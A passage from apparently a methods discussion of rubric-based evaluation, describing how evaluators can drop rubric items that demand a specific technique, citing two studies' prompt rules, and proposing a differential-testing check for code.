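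Finally, an evaluator can drop items that name a technique unless the task requires it. *Rubricon* and *Rubrics on Trial* both include such a rule in their prompts, and the latter forbids requiring "a particular solution" when the task leaves the choice open. Neither study measured the rule's effect separately, and a model may not follow it reliably. The alternative answers in *Rubrics on Trial* provide a stronger check because they can show that another method works just as well. For code, the evaluator can have a model rewrite a correct function without the named technique, then run both versions on a wide range of inputs. If their outputs match wherever the task specifies a result, the item does not belong under correctness.
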